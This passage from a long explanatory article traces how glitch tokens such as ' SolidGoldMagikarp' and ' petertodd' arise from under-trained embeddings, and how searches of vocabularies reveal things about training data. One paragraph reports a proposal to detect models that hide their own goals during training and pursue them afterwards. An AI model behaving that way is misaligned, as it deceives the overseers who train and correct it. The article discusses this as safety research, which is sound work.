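at every step. When a user finally types the string, the later layers therefore receive numbers that training never prepared them for.

Readers' experiments with ChatGPT in February 2023 fit this account. Asked to repeat "2+5=ertodd" exactly, ChatGPT wrote "2+5=7", and a reader pointed out that it gave the same answer when nothing followed the equals sign. It turned "There once was a Mechdragon from New Orleans" into a line about "a person". The model seems to have treated the token as a gap and filled it from the context. Another reader left out the leading space of " SolidGoldMagikarp" in a request to text-davinci-003, so the tokenizer split the string into "Solid" and "GoldMagikarp". The model answered "solid sectarian", reproducing the ordinary token but not "GoldMagikarp", which is itself a glitch token.

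On the output side, an unused token does receive a gradient. Write uᵢ for the token's row in the unembedding, so that its score is zᵢ = uᵢ · h. Let yᵢ be 1 for the token that really came next and 0 for all the others. Then

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ  and therefore  ∂L/∂uᵢ = (pᵢ − yᵢ) h

With a step size η, the software changes the row by −η(pᵢ − yᵢ)*h*. When the token is the correct next one, pᵢ − 1 is negative and the row moves towards *h*. Otherwise, the row moves away from *h*, and it moves further when the model gave the token a higher probability. An unused token is never the correct next one, so every position in the training text pushes its row away from *h* until the token's probability is close to zero.

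The same pushes draw unused tokens together. For two such tokens, *a* and *b*, the gap between their scores changes by −η(pₐ − p_b)|h|². The token with the higher score is pushed down harder, so the gap shrinks. Differences remain in directions that *h* never takes, so the rows end up close together but not identical.

#### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, "cat", "dog", X and Y, and the training text has two contexts. In the first, h = (1, 1) and the correct next token is "cat". In the second, h = (1, −1) and the correct next token is "dog". X and Y are never correct. "cat" and "dog" start at (0, 0), X at (0.2, 0) and Y at (−0.2, 0).

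In both contexts the scores are 0 for "cat" and "dog", 0.2 for X and −0.2 for Y, so the probabilities are 24.8%, 24.8%, 30.2% and 20.3%. X happens to be the favourite. One update with η = 1, adding up the pushes from both contexts, gives:

| Token | Start | Push from context 1 | Push from context 2 | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (0, 0) | +0.752 × (1, 1) | −0.248 × (1, −1) | (0.505, 1) |
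| dog | (0, 0) | −0.248 × (1, 1) | +0.752 × (1, −1) | (0.505, −1) |
| X | (0.2, 0) | −0.302 × (1, 1) | −0.302 × (1, −1) | (−0.405, 0) |
| Y | (−0.2, 0) | −0.203 × (1, 1) | −0.203 × (1, −1) | (−0.605, 0) |

The words have moved apart, while X and Y have moved in the same direction, halving the gap between them from 0.4 to 0.2.

After this single update, no value of *h* can make X the top-scoring token. X outscores Y only if the first coordinate of *h* is positive, and it outscores both "cat" and "dog" only if that coordinate is negative. X now lies inside the triangle whose corners are "cat", "dog" and Y. If the rest of the model produces h = (−1, 0), which points straight at X, X scores 0.405 and Y scores 0.605. At temperature 0 the program prints Y, much as davinci-instruct-beta printed one glitch token when the fellows asked for another. At temperature 1 it prints X with a probability of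 about 33% and Y with a probability of about 40%.

Real tables have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where it is much harder to surround a point, so the example shows only that such trapping is possible. *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random directions* tests for it by taking random directions as *h* and recording which token wins. About 1% of the vocabulary, 510 tokens, never won, including 85 of the 133 weird tokens, " SolidGoldMagikarp" among them. In a control with 50,257 random embeddings, every one won at least 16 times. So many of the weird tokens probably lie in the interior. But the other 48 need another explanation, and a model does not produce its *h* at random.

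A different commenter made a bolder prediction for GPT2-small. They wrote a short program that compared every row of the table with every other and listed the tokens whose own row scored lower than some other token's, as X does with Y. A model that aimed directly at a listed token should print the other one instead, and for many of the odd tokens the commenter expected this to be " pione", the beginning of "pioneer". The commenter was right that the model could not print these tokens at temperature 0, but it did not print " pione" in their place, presumably because it had never learned to aim at them.

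Failures to read a token and failures to write it can probably occur separately. Asked in Japanese who ゼウス (Zeus) was, ChatGPT introduced itself, as if the name were missing from the question. Asked for the father of Ares, it wrote ゼウス without trouble. The reader who tried this could not tell whether ChatGPT had printed the single token or built the name from smaller ones.

### Tied and untied embeddings

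GPT-2's embeddings are tied, so each token has a single row for both input and output. An unused token's row gets no updates from the input side, but the output side updates it throughout training, and the row that the fellows measured is the result of those updates. An untied model has separate input and output tables, so an unused token's input row should stay where it started, and only its output row should join the cluster.

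The commenter who explained the gradients therefore suspected that the fellows' clustering results were a by-product of tied embeddings and would not carry over to GPT-3, which they believed to be untied. An untied model with the same vocabulary could test this, but the commenter knew of none. Someone replied that GPT-J was one, according to a person who had worked on it. Its odd tokens were near the centroid too, so tying could not be the whole explanation.

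The distances that Rumbelow and Watkins published are more informative side by side:

| Model | Embeddings | Average distance from the centroid | Distance of the odd tokens in the extreme group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | tied | 3.39 | 1.53 to 1.54 | 0.45 |
| GPT2-xl | tied | 1.84 | 3.32 to 3.34 | 1.8 |
| GPT-J | untied | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In all three models many odd tokens lie at almost exactly the same distance from the centroid, and that distance can be small or large. In the worked example the centroid stays at (0, 0), because the pushes on the four rows always add up to zero. "cat" and "dog" lie 1.12 from it, X and Y only 0.41 and 0.61. If the common push on X and Y had been several times larger, they would have been the outermost points. Whether a tied model looks like GPT2-small or like GPT2-xl then depends on how far training moves the unused tokens compared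 with how widely it spreads the ordinary ones. This is an inference from the mechanism. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that the models started from differently distributed random values. They wanted to check this by inspecting copies saved partway through training, but had not yet done so.

GPT-J needs a separate explanation. Watkins (2023), in *Mapping the semantic void*, reports a consensus that the glitch tokens' embeddings had barely moved from their random starting points. He also puts the centroid about 1.72 from the origin. If the starting values were scattered closely around zero, as is usual, the untouched embeddings should still be near the origin, about 1.7 from the centroid, but they are only 0.06 from the centroid. This would make sense if the software had added the same vector to every embedding, shifting the untouched embeddings and the centroid together. Ordinary embeddings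 at a distance of 1 from the centroid would then have a length of about 2 (1.72² + 1² ≈ 2²), which is what Watkins measured, but he does not test this idea.

He had been more sceptical in an earlier comment, where he wrote that he and Rumbelow had ruled out the idea that closeness to the centroid shows that a row has moved little, because glitch tokens occur at all distances, as do some common words. " gmaxwell", for example, is at about the median distance in GPT2-small. These objections count against using distance as a test for glitch tokens, but not against the claim that the tokens were under-trained.

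Hubness does not compete with that claim either. It explains how the fellows came to notice the strings, but not why a model answers "distribute" when asked to repeat one. The reader who proposed hubness thought the whole phenomenon might be uninteresting and already well understood.

### Fragments of ordinary words

The list also contains tokens that cannot have come from a strange website. The fellows guessed that the origin of " practition" would remain a mystery, but the contributor who revisited the list in 2024 tried to explain it. The words " practitioner" and " practitioners" have their own tokens, which the tokenizer uses whenever either word occurs, so the model almost never receives " practition" alone. OpenWebText has 13 examples, mostly misspellings, broken lines and occasional uses of "practitioning".

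Readers pointed out that such fragments are ordinary leftovers of byte-pair encoding, which built " practition" (number 17629) before " practitioners" (24068) and " practitioner" (32110). A developer who trained the tokenizer and the model on exactly the same text would still get a few tokens like this, as Land and Bartolo's ten confirmed cases in GPT-NeoX suggest. The mechanism is then the same, since the token hardly ever appears in the input or is the right answer.

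Not every fragment fails. In GPT-2, "ortunately" behaved like a glitch token but " volunte" did not, presumably because " volunte" appeared on its own often enough. Vocabulary numbers help identify a fragment only when it has a single parent. " TheNitrome" is right next to its parent, " TheNitromeFan", but " practition" is more than 6,000 places from its nearest parent because two common words share it. The three "practition" tokens are also in the vocabularies of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so this kind of leftover is not limited to GPT-2's data.

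### Reading meaning into " petertodd"

The mechanism predicts that a model will mishandle certain tokens, but not what it will print instead. For the token " petertodd", Watkins thought that what the model printed was the more important question. In January 2023 he added the word "immediately" to his usual request and happened to try it on that token. The model davinci-instruct-beta spelled out, letter by letter, a sentence about nothing being fair in this world of madness. At temperature 0 it gave two answers about equally often, this one and a long run of the letter n.

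Watkins then ran many more prompts on several GPT-3 models. davinci-instruct-beta's poems about " petertodd" were mostly about death, tyranny and decay. text-davinci-003 usually wrote about something else. In 2,000 poems at temperature 0.7, it mentioned " Leilan" in 1,042, " Pyrrha" in 488 and " Skydragon" in 485. Only 12 mentioned " petertodd" (0.6%, though the post gives 6%). He concluded that machine-learning theory might explain why the token caused erratic behaviour, but not why it caused this particular kind.

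The pattern is real. Watkins published large batches of output without selection, and a ratio of 1,042 to 12 is too large to be a sampling accident. The evidence for the meaning he looked for in it is much weaker. He found the first striking sentence after trying a long list of tokens with many wordings, and a search like that will eventually turn up something that sounds ominous. Several of his prompts also influenced the tone of the output. A request for the story of petertodd and a duck, for example, invites a folk tale with a villain.

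The names Leilan, Pyrrha and Skydragon come from characters in Puzzle & Dragons, a game full of gods and dragons. Because the embedding rows of under-trained tokens are bunched together, one would also expect a model to substitute one such token for another, but the bunching does not explain why " petertodd" turned into " Leilan" so much more often than into anything else.

Others suggested causes for the dark tone that don't involve a hidden character. Greg Maxwell, the Bitcoin developer behind " gmaxwell", wrote that he and Peter Todd had received a great deal of abuse on Reddit. He wondered whether the abuse had been in the text used to build the tokenizer and was later filtered out of the training data. Another reader noted that such names often appear next to cryptographic hashes, long strings that a model cannot predict, and thought this might distort how the model handles the name.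 Neither idea was tested, and the second, at least, requires that the model saw the token in training.

Some people went much further than Watkins. Religion Watch's *Self-generated spirituality by AI?* (2025) describes researchers and devotees who claim to have found "quasi-autonomous mythological entities" in the architecture of language models, such as " petertodd" and Leilan.

### The end of access to GPT-3

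OpenAI shut down all the GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024. *′ petertodd’’s last stand* (2024) describes Watkins's last weeks with them. Someone online had suggested that he and Rumbelow had made up their results, so he set out to record the best-known answers on video before the shutdown. Several had changed. In early 2023, davinci-instruct-beta had responded with the same insult every time it was asked to repeat "?????-?????-". By the end of the year it gave the insult in about 3% of attempts and repeated the string correctly in the rest, which Watkins had believed it could not do. He could not find out what OpenAI had changed, and thought it unlikely that the glitch tokens were the reason for the change. He had also come to think that ChatGPT's recovery in February 2023 was probably due to a move to the larger vocabulary, not to a repair.

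The shutdown left the central explanation unverified on the models that had produced the insults. Those who worked out the mechanism had access only to the parameters of GPT-2 and GPT-J. Watkins had tried an indirect test in *Mapping the semantic void*. When he placed an artificial embedding at GPT-J's centroid and asked for its definition, GPT-J answered "a person who is not a member of a group". GPT-3 gave very similar definitions for several glitch tokens, so he inferred that these tokens also lay at unusual distances from their centroid. The inference is weak because GPT models apparently also answer with a person who is a member of a group when the prompt gives them nothing to define, so such definitions may just be their default.

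Watkins asked OpenAI to keep some research access to GPT-3 and to publish its embeddings. He argued that GPT-2 and GPT-J were too shallow to show some of the effects reliably and that outsiders could not study GPT-4's base model. Work on " petertodd" still continued on the smaller models. *Exploring the petertodd / Leilan duality in GPT-2 and GPT-J* had both models complete sentences such as one beginning 'The archetypes " Leilan" and " petertodd" represent, respectively'. It includes Claude Opus's summary of the GPT-2 output, in which " petertodd" is a ruler, a king, a patriarch or a priest. Kings and priests are typical answers to a prompt about archetypes, so the result is weak evidence about the tokens without a comparison using two ordinary names.

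## What hand searches revealed about later models

A model's answer to a glitch token depends on parts of its training that the developer usually keeps private, so outsiders can also use the tokens to learn about those parts. In the same month as the fellows' first post, janus used them to work out which base model each of OpenAI's instruct models was built on. Over the next three years, other people searched the vocabularies of newer models and drew conclusions about the text the developers had collected.

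### Matching instruct models to their base models

*Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models*, by the pseudonymous researchers janus and jdp, starts from a guess that the embeddings of under-trained tokens stay near their random starting values, which may happen to resemble those of an ordinary word. Two models that started from the same random values should then garble such a token in the same way. An instruct model starts as a copy of its base model, so it should inherit the base model's mistakes. The idea was public by 2 February 2023, when a poster in the Twitter thread *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023) described pairing models this way.

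janus first compared answers by eye. When told to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", text-davinci-002 answered "disperse", while text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT answered "distribute". The base model code-davinci-002 gave both words, and davinci gave neither. This did not work for the smaller models because a small base model's answers vary too much. janus therefore turned to the token probabilities that OpenAI's API returned at the time. For each instruct model, janus found a token that it strongly favoured at the start of its answer, then looked up the probability that each of five base models gave to the same token.

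| Instruct model | Favoured token | Highest base model | Next highest | janus's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | "Re" | ada, 0.30% | davinci, 0.20% | ada |
| text-babbage-001 | "An" | babbage, 0.46% | code-davinci-002, 0.19% | babbage |
| text-curie-001 | "Go" | curie, 2.8% | code-davinci-002, 0.007% | curie |
| text-davinci-001 | "inc" | babbage, 0.016% | code-davinci-002, 0.007% | no match |
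| davinci-instruct-beta | "e" | babbage, 0.07% | davinci, 0.06% | no match |
| text-davinci-002 | "dis" | code-davinci-002, 32% | davinci, 0.04% | code-davinci-002 |
| text-davinci-003 | "dist" | code-davinci-002, 33% | ada, 0.06% | code-davinci-002 |

The matches with curie and code-davinci-002 are convincing, since in each case the leading base model's probability is several hundred times that of the next. The match with ada is weak. The babbage result shows how much the matching depended on judgement. janus accepted babbage as the match for text-babbage-001 but not for text-davinci-001, although it led by a factor of about 2.5 in both cases. The much lower probabilities in the second case may justify the different decisions, but janus set no threshold in advance and changed the wording of the prompt from one model to another.

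OpenAI had already disclosed the link that the test recovered best. Its index of models for researchers, since removed, introduced the name GPT-3.5 and so revealed that text-davinci-002 was not based on GPT-3. The post treats the role of code-davinci-002 as known. The three smaller matches agree with the models' names. OpenAI's names also place text-davinci-001 and davinci-instruct-beta in the GPT-3 family. The only GPT-3 base model of that size on the API was davinci, but the test linked neither model to it. Either the test failed to detect the connection or OpenAI had started from a version of davinci that it never offered to the public.

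jdp had a larger purpose in mind. Some researchers worry that a model could learn goals of its own, behave well throughout training and pursue those goals afterwards. jdp proposed recording how small models with this fault respond to nonsense inputs, then stopping a large training run early if the same pattern appeared. One commenter objected that the experiment had told models apart by differences in their random starting values, which may mean nothing, whereas the plan needs a pattern that is specific to deception. Another wanted to see how often the method gives false matches and misses real ones, measured on models whose origins the tester knows.

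### Searching the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 vocabulary

When ChatGPT moved to a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, " SolidGoldMagikarp" was split into five ordinary tokens, but the new vocabulary had its own glitch tokens. The fellows' clustering method no longer worked because OpenAI had published the vocabulary file but not the embeddings. In *SmartyHeaderCode*, a spring 2023 post, the LessWrong member AdamYedidia used the order of the file instead. Later tokens tend to be longer and rarer, so AdamYedidia checked tokens 98,000 to 99,999, skipping any with punctuation.

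AdamYedidia asked the models to repeat each token and to spell it with hyphens between the letters. Spelling is harder because a model isn't given a token's letters and can only have learned them from its training text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could repeat "legalArgumentException" and "edTextBox" but sometimes misspelled them. The only tokens they couldn't repeat were "SmartyHeaderCode", "APolynomial" and " davidjl". GPT-4 mostly responded as if these tokens weren't there, and GPT-3.5 made up replacements.

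A reader who tried gpt-3.5-turbo through the API could reproduce only " davidjl". AdamYedidia replied with the exact prompt and the answers at temperature 0, which were "AndHashCode" for "SmartyHeaderCode" and "A polynomial" for "APolynomial". Differences in prompt wording may explain why the results differed, as they did for many of the GPT-3 tokens.

In June 2023 the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that GPT-4 turned the string into "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". The string is the start of the username davidjl123, which belongs to the leading counter on r/counting and had already caused problems under the old vocabulary. Willison gives its token number as 23282, which is well outside the range that AdamYedidia searched and may be its number in the older vocabulary.

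This username's survival suggests that OpenAI again used text from r/counting, or something like it, to build the new vocabulary. OpenAI had already released that vocabulary when ChatGPT's behaviour changed in February, so the username's survival doesn't show that the company ignored the fellows' findings.

*A Search for More ChatGPT / GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 "Unspeakable" Glitch Tokens*, from May 2023, covers a much larger range, tokens 70,000 to 97,999. Its author used the free ChatGPT page. One script wrote prompts listing 200 tokens each, one per line, for ChatGPT to copy, and another compared the copy with the original list. The author then tested each missing token in separate conversations, asking ChatGPT twice to repeat it, once to spell it and once to give its meaning.

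A hand search turned up 38 tokens that ChatGPT usually couldn't repeat and 11 more that it replaced with a different word almost every time. The most erratic was " ForCanBeConverted", to which gpt-3.5-turbo gave a different response in each of ten attempts at temperature 0. But gpt-3.5-turbo correctly repeated four of the 38 tokens, so the list partly depends on which product the author searched. Long conversations also caused false alarms, because ordinary tokens sometimes began to behave like glitch tokens after the author had used several real ones.

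The author found anomalies more often towards the lower numbers and correctly expected many more to exist. A year later, *AnomaLLMy* (Waligóra, 2024) reported 413 major and 65 minor anomalies in the same vocabulary after an automated API search that cost $24.39.

Most of the tokens from the hand searches look like names from program code, such as " PropelException" and "useRalativeImagePath". The misspelling in the second suggests that one program or family of programs repeated it many times. " guiActive" resembles the Kerbal Space Program properties in the old vocabulary. These names are good evidence of what text OpenAI trained the tokenizer on. The models fail on them, which suggests that little of the same code reached the models' training text.

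AdamYedidia doubted that single anomalous tokens explained every failure. Working with GPT-2, AdamYedidia repeatedly chose the token the model rated least likely to come next, leaving out tokens already known to be anomalous, to build a string that begins "Archdemoniferationarnaev". GPT-2 garbled this string when told to repeat it, although it copied a string of random letters with many more tokens. Some failures may therefore come from an extremely unlikely sequence of tokens, each of which the model can handle alone. AdamYedidia found no comparable string for GPT-4, whose next-token probabilities were not available to guide the search.

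### Spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 with another new vocabulary, of about 200,000 tokens, which OpenAI intended to handle languages other than English more efficiently. Tianle Cai, a doctoral student at Princeton University, found that most of its longest Chinese tokens were phrases from spam and pornography websites, according to the AI Incident Database's *GPT-4o's Chinese Tokens Reportedly Compromised by Spam and Pornography*, which dates the incident to 14 May. The longest was an advertisement for free pornographic videos. Cai, who put the list on GitHub, needed no access to the model because the vocabulary is a public file that anyone can sort by length.

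MIT Technology Review covered the story within days. Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* quotes the magazine's count of more than 90 spam phrases among the 100 longest Chinese tokens. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions before publication, according to the copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. In the text that Fanatical Futurist (2024) reprinted, Cai concludes only that the tokenizer's text is "not clean", which the list establishes.

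OpenAI may have removed the phrases from its data after building the tokenizer and before training GPT-4o, so their presence in the vocabulary doesn't show that the model learned its Chinese from pornography sites. *Problematic Tokens* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces GPT-4o's invented answers in languages such as Chinese and Korean to a vocabulary that was independent of the model's training data. If this is right, the phrases cause problems because they appeared too rarely in that data.

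*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) uses models' vocabularies to estimate how polluted their training data is. Of the nine vocabularies it covers, which are used by 23 models, GPT's was the worst, with more than 23% of the tokens longer than two Chinese characters related to pornography or gambling. The study also uses a token's number as a clue to how often it appeared in the training text. From one pornographic token and three shorter tokens contained in it, the study estimates that related websites may make up 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training text. By its count, open collections such as mC4 are 2–3% polluted, and adding spam to open collections can reproduce the pattern of tokens seen in GPT's vocabulary.

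That last step shows that this kind of spam would be enough to produce such tokens. The estimate of 0.5% is much weaker evidence about the model. Token numbers reflect frequencies in the tokenizer's text, so the estimate applies to the training text only if OpenAI used similar text for both. Glitch behaviour suggests that the two texts differ. The study acknowledges having no ground truth for OpenAI's data.

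OpenAI's model card *gpt-oss* describes the tokenizer of the open-weight models it released in 2025 as an extension of GPT-4o's, with 201,088 entries. Every embedding belongs to a vocabulary entry, so replacing the vocabulary is a large job, and OpenAI's decision to keep it is only weak evidence that the company thought the spam in it was harmless.

### A catalogue for DeepSeek

*Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, a post that Willison recommended on his blog on 26 January 2025, covers the Chinese company DeepSeek's base and chat model V3 and its reasoning model R1. Their parameters were public, but the post's author tested them through DeepSeek's chat API, which was cheap and had no limit on the number of requests. After cutting the vocabulary from 128,000 tokens to 70,698, the author asked V3 to repeat each remaining token, using two slightly different prompts. The author then threw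 out trivial differences such as extra spaces and looked at the rest by hand. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* gives these examples among others:

| Token | What V3 produced | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "CHANTABILITY" | "MERCHANTABILITY" | V3 saw the fragment almost only inside the longer word |
| "everydaycalculation" | "percentcalc", "VisualFractions" | V3 learned that the token goes with pages about arithmetic |
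| "kasarangang" | words beginning with K, "°C" | V3 saw the word in text about temperature |
| "Kapunoang" | nothing, the previous word, or any word that fits | V3 saw the token rarely or never |
| " Nameeee" | emoji, arrows, "MR" | unknown |

The third column shows why a glitch alone isn't enough to determine whether a string was in the training text. "kasarangang" is a word in Cebuano, a Philippine language, and the author thinks its link with temperature comes from the Cebuano Wikipedia. If so, V3 trained on text containing the word, but not enough to repeat the token reliably. Tokens such as "Kapunoang" look more like strings that never appeared in the training text after DeepSeek built the vocabulary. The author offered this only as a guess and had not looked at the embeddings, although they were available.

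When the author sent R1 one of the English tokens alone, it usually failed in one of two ways. Sometimes it answered a very specific unasked question, typically about arithmetic. At other times it treated the token as the marker that ends its reasoning and stopped reasoning early. The second failure matters more in practice than a misspelling, because a stray string in a document might cause it.

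Readers found two mistakes in the search of DeepSeek's vocabulary. The author had discarded nearly half the entries because they looked like broken Unicode, and believed that the tokenizer had cut Chinese characters into pieces. A commenter pointed out that most of these entries turn into normal text when passed through the tokenizer's own decoder. They looked broken because the file stores each byte as a stand-in character. So the search skipped most of the model's Chinese vocabulary, and it can't show whether the tokenizer picked up spam as GPT-4o's did.

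The other mistake was putting quotation marks around the tokens in both prompts. "_POSTSUPERSCRIPT" is one token on its own, but an opening quotation mark makes the tokenizer split it into pieces that V3 can copy. The search therefore missed this token, but the commenter who tried it without the marks found that DeepSeek always read it as "^". Another reader noted that without the same test on other models, the catalogue doesn't show whether DeepSeek has more glitch tokens than usual. The post records no reply from DeepSeek.

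### Testing whether GPT-5 had seen the spam

OpenAI released the parameters of gpt-oss, which shares its vocabulary with GPT-5, whose parameters are private. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, used gpt-oss to choose tokens and then tested them on both models. Finke's opening example is an Abkhaz word for "population". Asked to repeat it, GPT-5 gave a Malayalam word for "people". The answer is wrong but close in meaning, so GPT-5 had probably learned something about the token.

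Finke measured the length of each embedding in gpt-oss, the square root of the sum of its squared values. About 936 tokens had embeddings with lengths near 2. Most were reserved entries and stray bytes, and Finke concluded that they had never occurred in training and that weight decay had shrunk their embeddings. The longest English embeddings, such as those of " accordingly" and " code", had lengths around 240. Unexpectedly, many Chinese gambling and pornography phrases had embeddings with lengths around 200, although unused tokens should have been in the short group.

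A commenter replied that several factors affect length, and that the weight decay argument works only if the input and output tables are separate. The model card doesn't include the details needed to settle this.

In another test, Finke took the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings and asked five models (GPT-5, two smaller versions of it and the two gpt-oss models) to translate each token and name its language, four times per model. GPT-5 was right every time on 18 of the 49 phrases in the published table and wrong every time on 19. The model receives each phrase as a single unit and can't work out its meaning from the characters, so a correct translation is good evidence that the token occurred in training. This is one of the few ways an outsider can show that a particular string was in a closed model's training text.

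Claude 4, which Finke used as a control, answered every question correctly, which shows that the questions were fair. It is not evidence of what Anthropic trained on, because Claude has its own tokenizer, which may split the same phrase into several ordinary tokens.

Finke called the result strong evidence that the models were trained on phrases from adult websites. The phrases needn't have come directly from those sites, because GitHub also contains spam and lists of phrases for moderators to block. A blocklist would put a phrase into the training text without the page it came from. Finke tested this explanation by counting GitHub search results for each phrase. The rank correlation between those counts and the number of correct answers was 0.448, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Finke notes that phrases common on GitHub may be common everywhere.

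The finding doesn't contradict OpenAI's model card, in which the company describes filtering for harmful content, especially about biological weapons, but makes no promise about pornography. One reader asked why anybody should care, since developers are known to collect text from all over the web. Finke answered that developers presumably want to exclude these phrases, so their presence shows that the filters could be better. Finke also offered to help OpenAI fix the problem, but no response appears in the post.

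### Reading clusters from the output table

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, tries to learn about training data without running the model at all. The method splits the output table *W* by singular value decomposition into a ranked set of directions. Each direction *k* has a strength sₖ, a list *u*ₖ with a number for every token, and a direction *v*ₖ in the space of *h*, the model's summary of the text so far. The scores of all the tokens are then

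z = Wh = Σₖ sₖ (vₖ · h) uₖ

so when *h* points along *v*ₖ, the tokens with the highest numbers in *u*ₖ gain most. Miyashita lists the top 20 tokens for the 30 strongest directions in gpt-oss-120b, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, all of which predate 2026. In Gemma, the most tightly grouped list consists of English words in the old spelling with a long s, from which Miyashita concludes that Google trained on a large amount of text printed before the nineteenth century.

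Miyashita writes that glitch tokens are under-represented in the training text, while a list of related tokens in a strong direction suggests over-representation. In the four-token example used earlier to explain the training of unused tokens, however, a strong direction also lists tokens that never occur in the training text. After one update, "cat" is at (0.505, 1), "dog" at (0.505, −1), and the two unused tokens, X and Y, at (−0.405, 0) and (−0.605, 0). The decomposition gives a vertical direction of strength 1.41 and a horizontal one of strength 1.02. In the horizontal direction, "cat" and "dog" have the value 0.50, X has −0.40 and Y has −0.59.

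The software's choice of sign is arbitrary. Reversing all the signs in *u* and *v* gives an equally valid decomposition and puts Y and X at the top of the list. Miyashita also rates each list by the average cosine similarity of its rows, which measures how closely they point the same way. "cat" and "dog" score −0.59, while X and Y, the two tokens that never occurred, score the maximum of 1 and so form the most coherent group in this example.

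A tight group in a real model could therefore come from very frequent strings or from rare ones that training pushed in the same direction. Old spellings in Gemma's vocabulary imply that the tokenizer's text included old books, but finding out whether Gemma trained on many of them would require running the model and checking which way *h* usually points.

Miyashita's detector for glitch tokens is better supported. It adds up sₖ|uₖ| for each token over all directions, which is a slightly different way of measuring the length of the token's output row. In the example, X and Y get the lowest totals, 0.405 and 0.605, against 1.505 for the two words. In gpt-oss-120b the average is 9.95, and a group of Chinese gambling phrases scores about 0.87. Miyashita flags 9,819 tokens, 4.88% of the vocabulary, but has not checked the list against tokens known to fail, and some are probably just rare.

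Finke found long input embeddings for similar phrases. The two results are compatible only if gpt-oss has separate input and output tables, because a row's length can't exceed its score in Miyashita's measure. This answers the commenter's question about whether the tables are tied, but it doesn't explain the long input embeddings. Together, the evidence suggests that many of the gambling phrases were rare in training, and GPT-5's correct translations suggest that some of the spam did appear in the training data.

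Miyashita lists "ForCanBeConvertedToF" among the low-scoring tokens in Qwen. The May 2023 search found almost the same string in OpenAI's vocabulary. Two companies are unlikely to have ended up with such an odd fragment independently unless they used much the same text, and Alibaba may have reused entries from OpenAI's public file. If it did, a string in Qwen's vocabulary may be no evidence of what text Alibaba collected.

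Miyashita's most serious claim is that Qwen contains several groups of words that Miyashita describes as ethically inappropriate to print. They appear in both the base and the instruct model, so the instruct training did not remove them. Because the paper doesn't print the words, readers can't judge whether they are offensive, or whether they ended up in the model through frequent use or neglect. Qwen's parameters are public, so anyone can rerun the analysis, but they would have to guess which words Miyashita meant.

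## Automated searches for glitch tokens

Hand searches relied on guessing which part of a vocabulary to read. In 2024 Land and Bartolo released a program that ranks a model's tokens by how little training each seems to have had, then tests the most suspicious ones. It runs on models in the format used by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, so anyone with a model's weights could repeat the search. Other groups, mostly at universities in China and Singapore, later developed other search methods, and then repairs.

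### Ranking tokens by their weights

The program starts with the tokenizer alone. It turns each token into text, tokenizes that text and checks whether the same token number returns. If it doesn't, ordinary typing can never produce that token, and Land and Bartolo call it unreachable. The usual cause is a configuration error, or a clash between entries the tokenizer learned and entries the developer added by hand. Some other tokens hold only part of a character's bytes and cannot become readable text by themselves. The program lists both groups separately because it can't build test prompts from them.

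The remaining tokens get a score from the model's weights. Training pushes the unembedding rows of unused tokens in a common direction, so a row that points that way is suspicious. To find the direction, Land and Bartolo pick *m* tokens that almost certainly never occurred in training, such as reserved entries that the developer left empty, and average their rows. They then measure the angle between this average, *r*, and the row uᵢ of every other token:

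r = (1/m) Σⱼ uⱼ  and  Cᵢ = 1 − (uᵢ · r) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖r‖)

The score Cᵢ, called the cosine distance, is 0 when the two vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. In the earlier four-token example, if Y is the known unused token, X scores 0 and "cat" and "dog" both score 1.45.

For models with separate input and output embedding tables, a simpler score is the length ‖eᵢ‖ of the token's input embedding, which doesn't require choosing reference tokens. An unused token's input embedding hardly grows in training, so a token with a short one may be a glitch token. But the score depends on how the developer applied weight decay. The first version of OLMo was trained without weight decay on its embeddings, so Land and Bartolo had to use its output embeddings instead.

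Neither score has a natural cut-off, so the program tests the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary. For each token, it gives the model three prompts that repeat the token many times, for example as the input and output of a device that copies whatever it receives. If the token is normal, the model predicts it as the continuation with near certainty. A token counts as confirmed only if its probability stays below 1% under all three prompts.

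Land and Bartolo checked the method against token counts from OLMo's training text, and the scores for OLMo v1.7 followed those counts across ten orders of magnitude. They also ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens, and 191 failed. The 2% shortlist included 175 of them (175 to 179, depending on the version of the score), so it missed about one in twelve.

### What the search found in open models

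Land and Bartolo report that severely under-trained tokens typically make up 0.1–1% of a vocabulary. Individual models vary more than that:

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed / tested | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 / 999 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 / 999 | 0.40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 20 / 639 | 0.06% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 / 2,540 | 0.43% |
| Command R | 255,029 | 306 / 5,012 | 0.12% |
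| Command R+ | 255,029 | 75 / 5,012 | 0.03% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 / 5,117 | 1.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 / 5,117 | 0.31% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 / 2,966 | 1.6% |

The figure for Qwen is probably too low. The test confirmed 83% of the shortlisted tokens as glitch tokens, which suggests that many more fell just below the 2% cut-off.

Reusing another model's tokenizer is one of the main risk factors for glitch tokens. GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 both took GPT-2's vocabulary but trained on different text, and they have more confirmed glitch tokens than GPT-2 itself. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is one of them in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. Qwen and Llama 3 extended GPT-4's vocabulary and inherited its bad entries, including " ForCanBeConverted".

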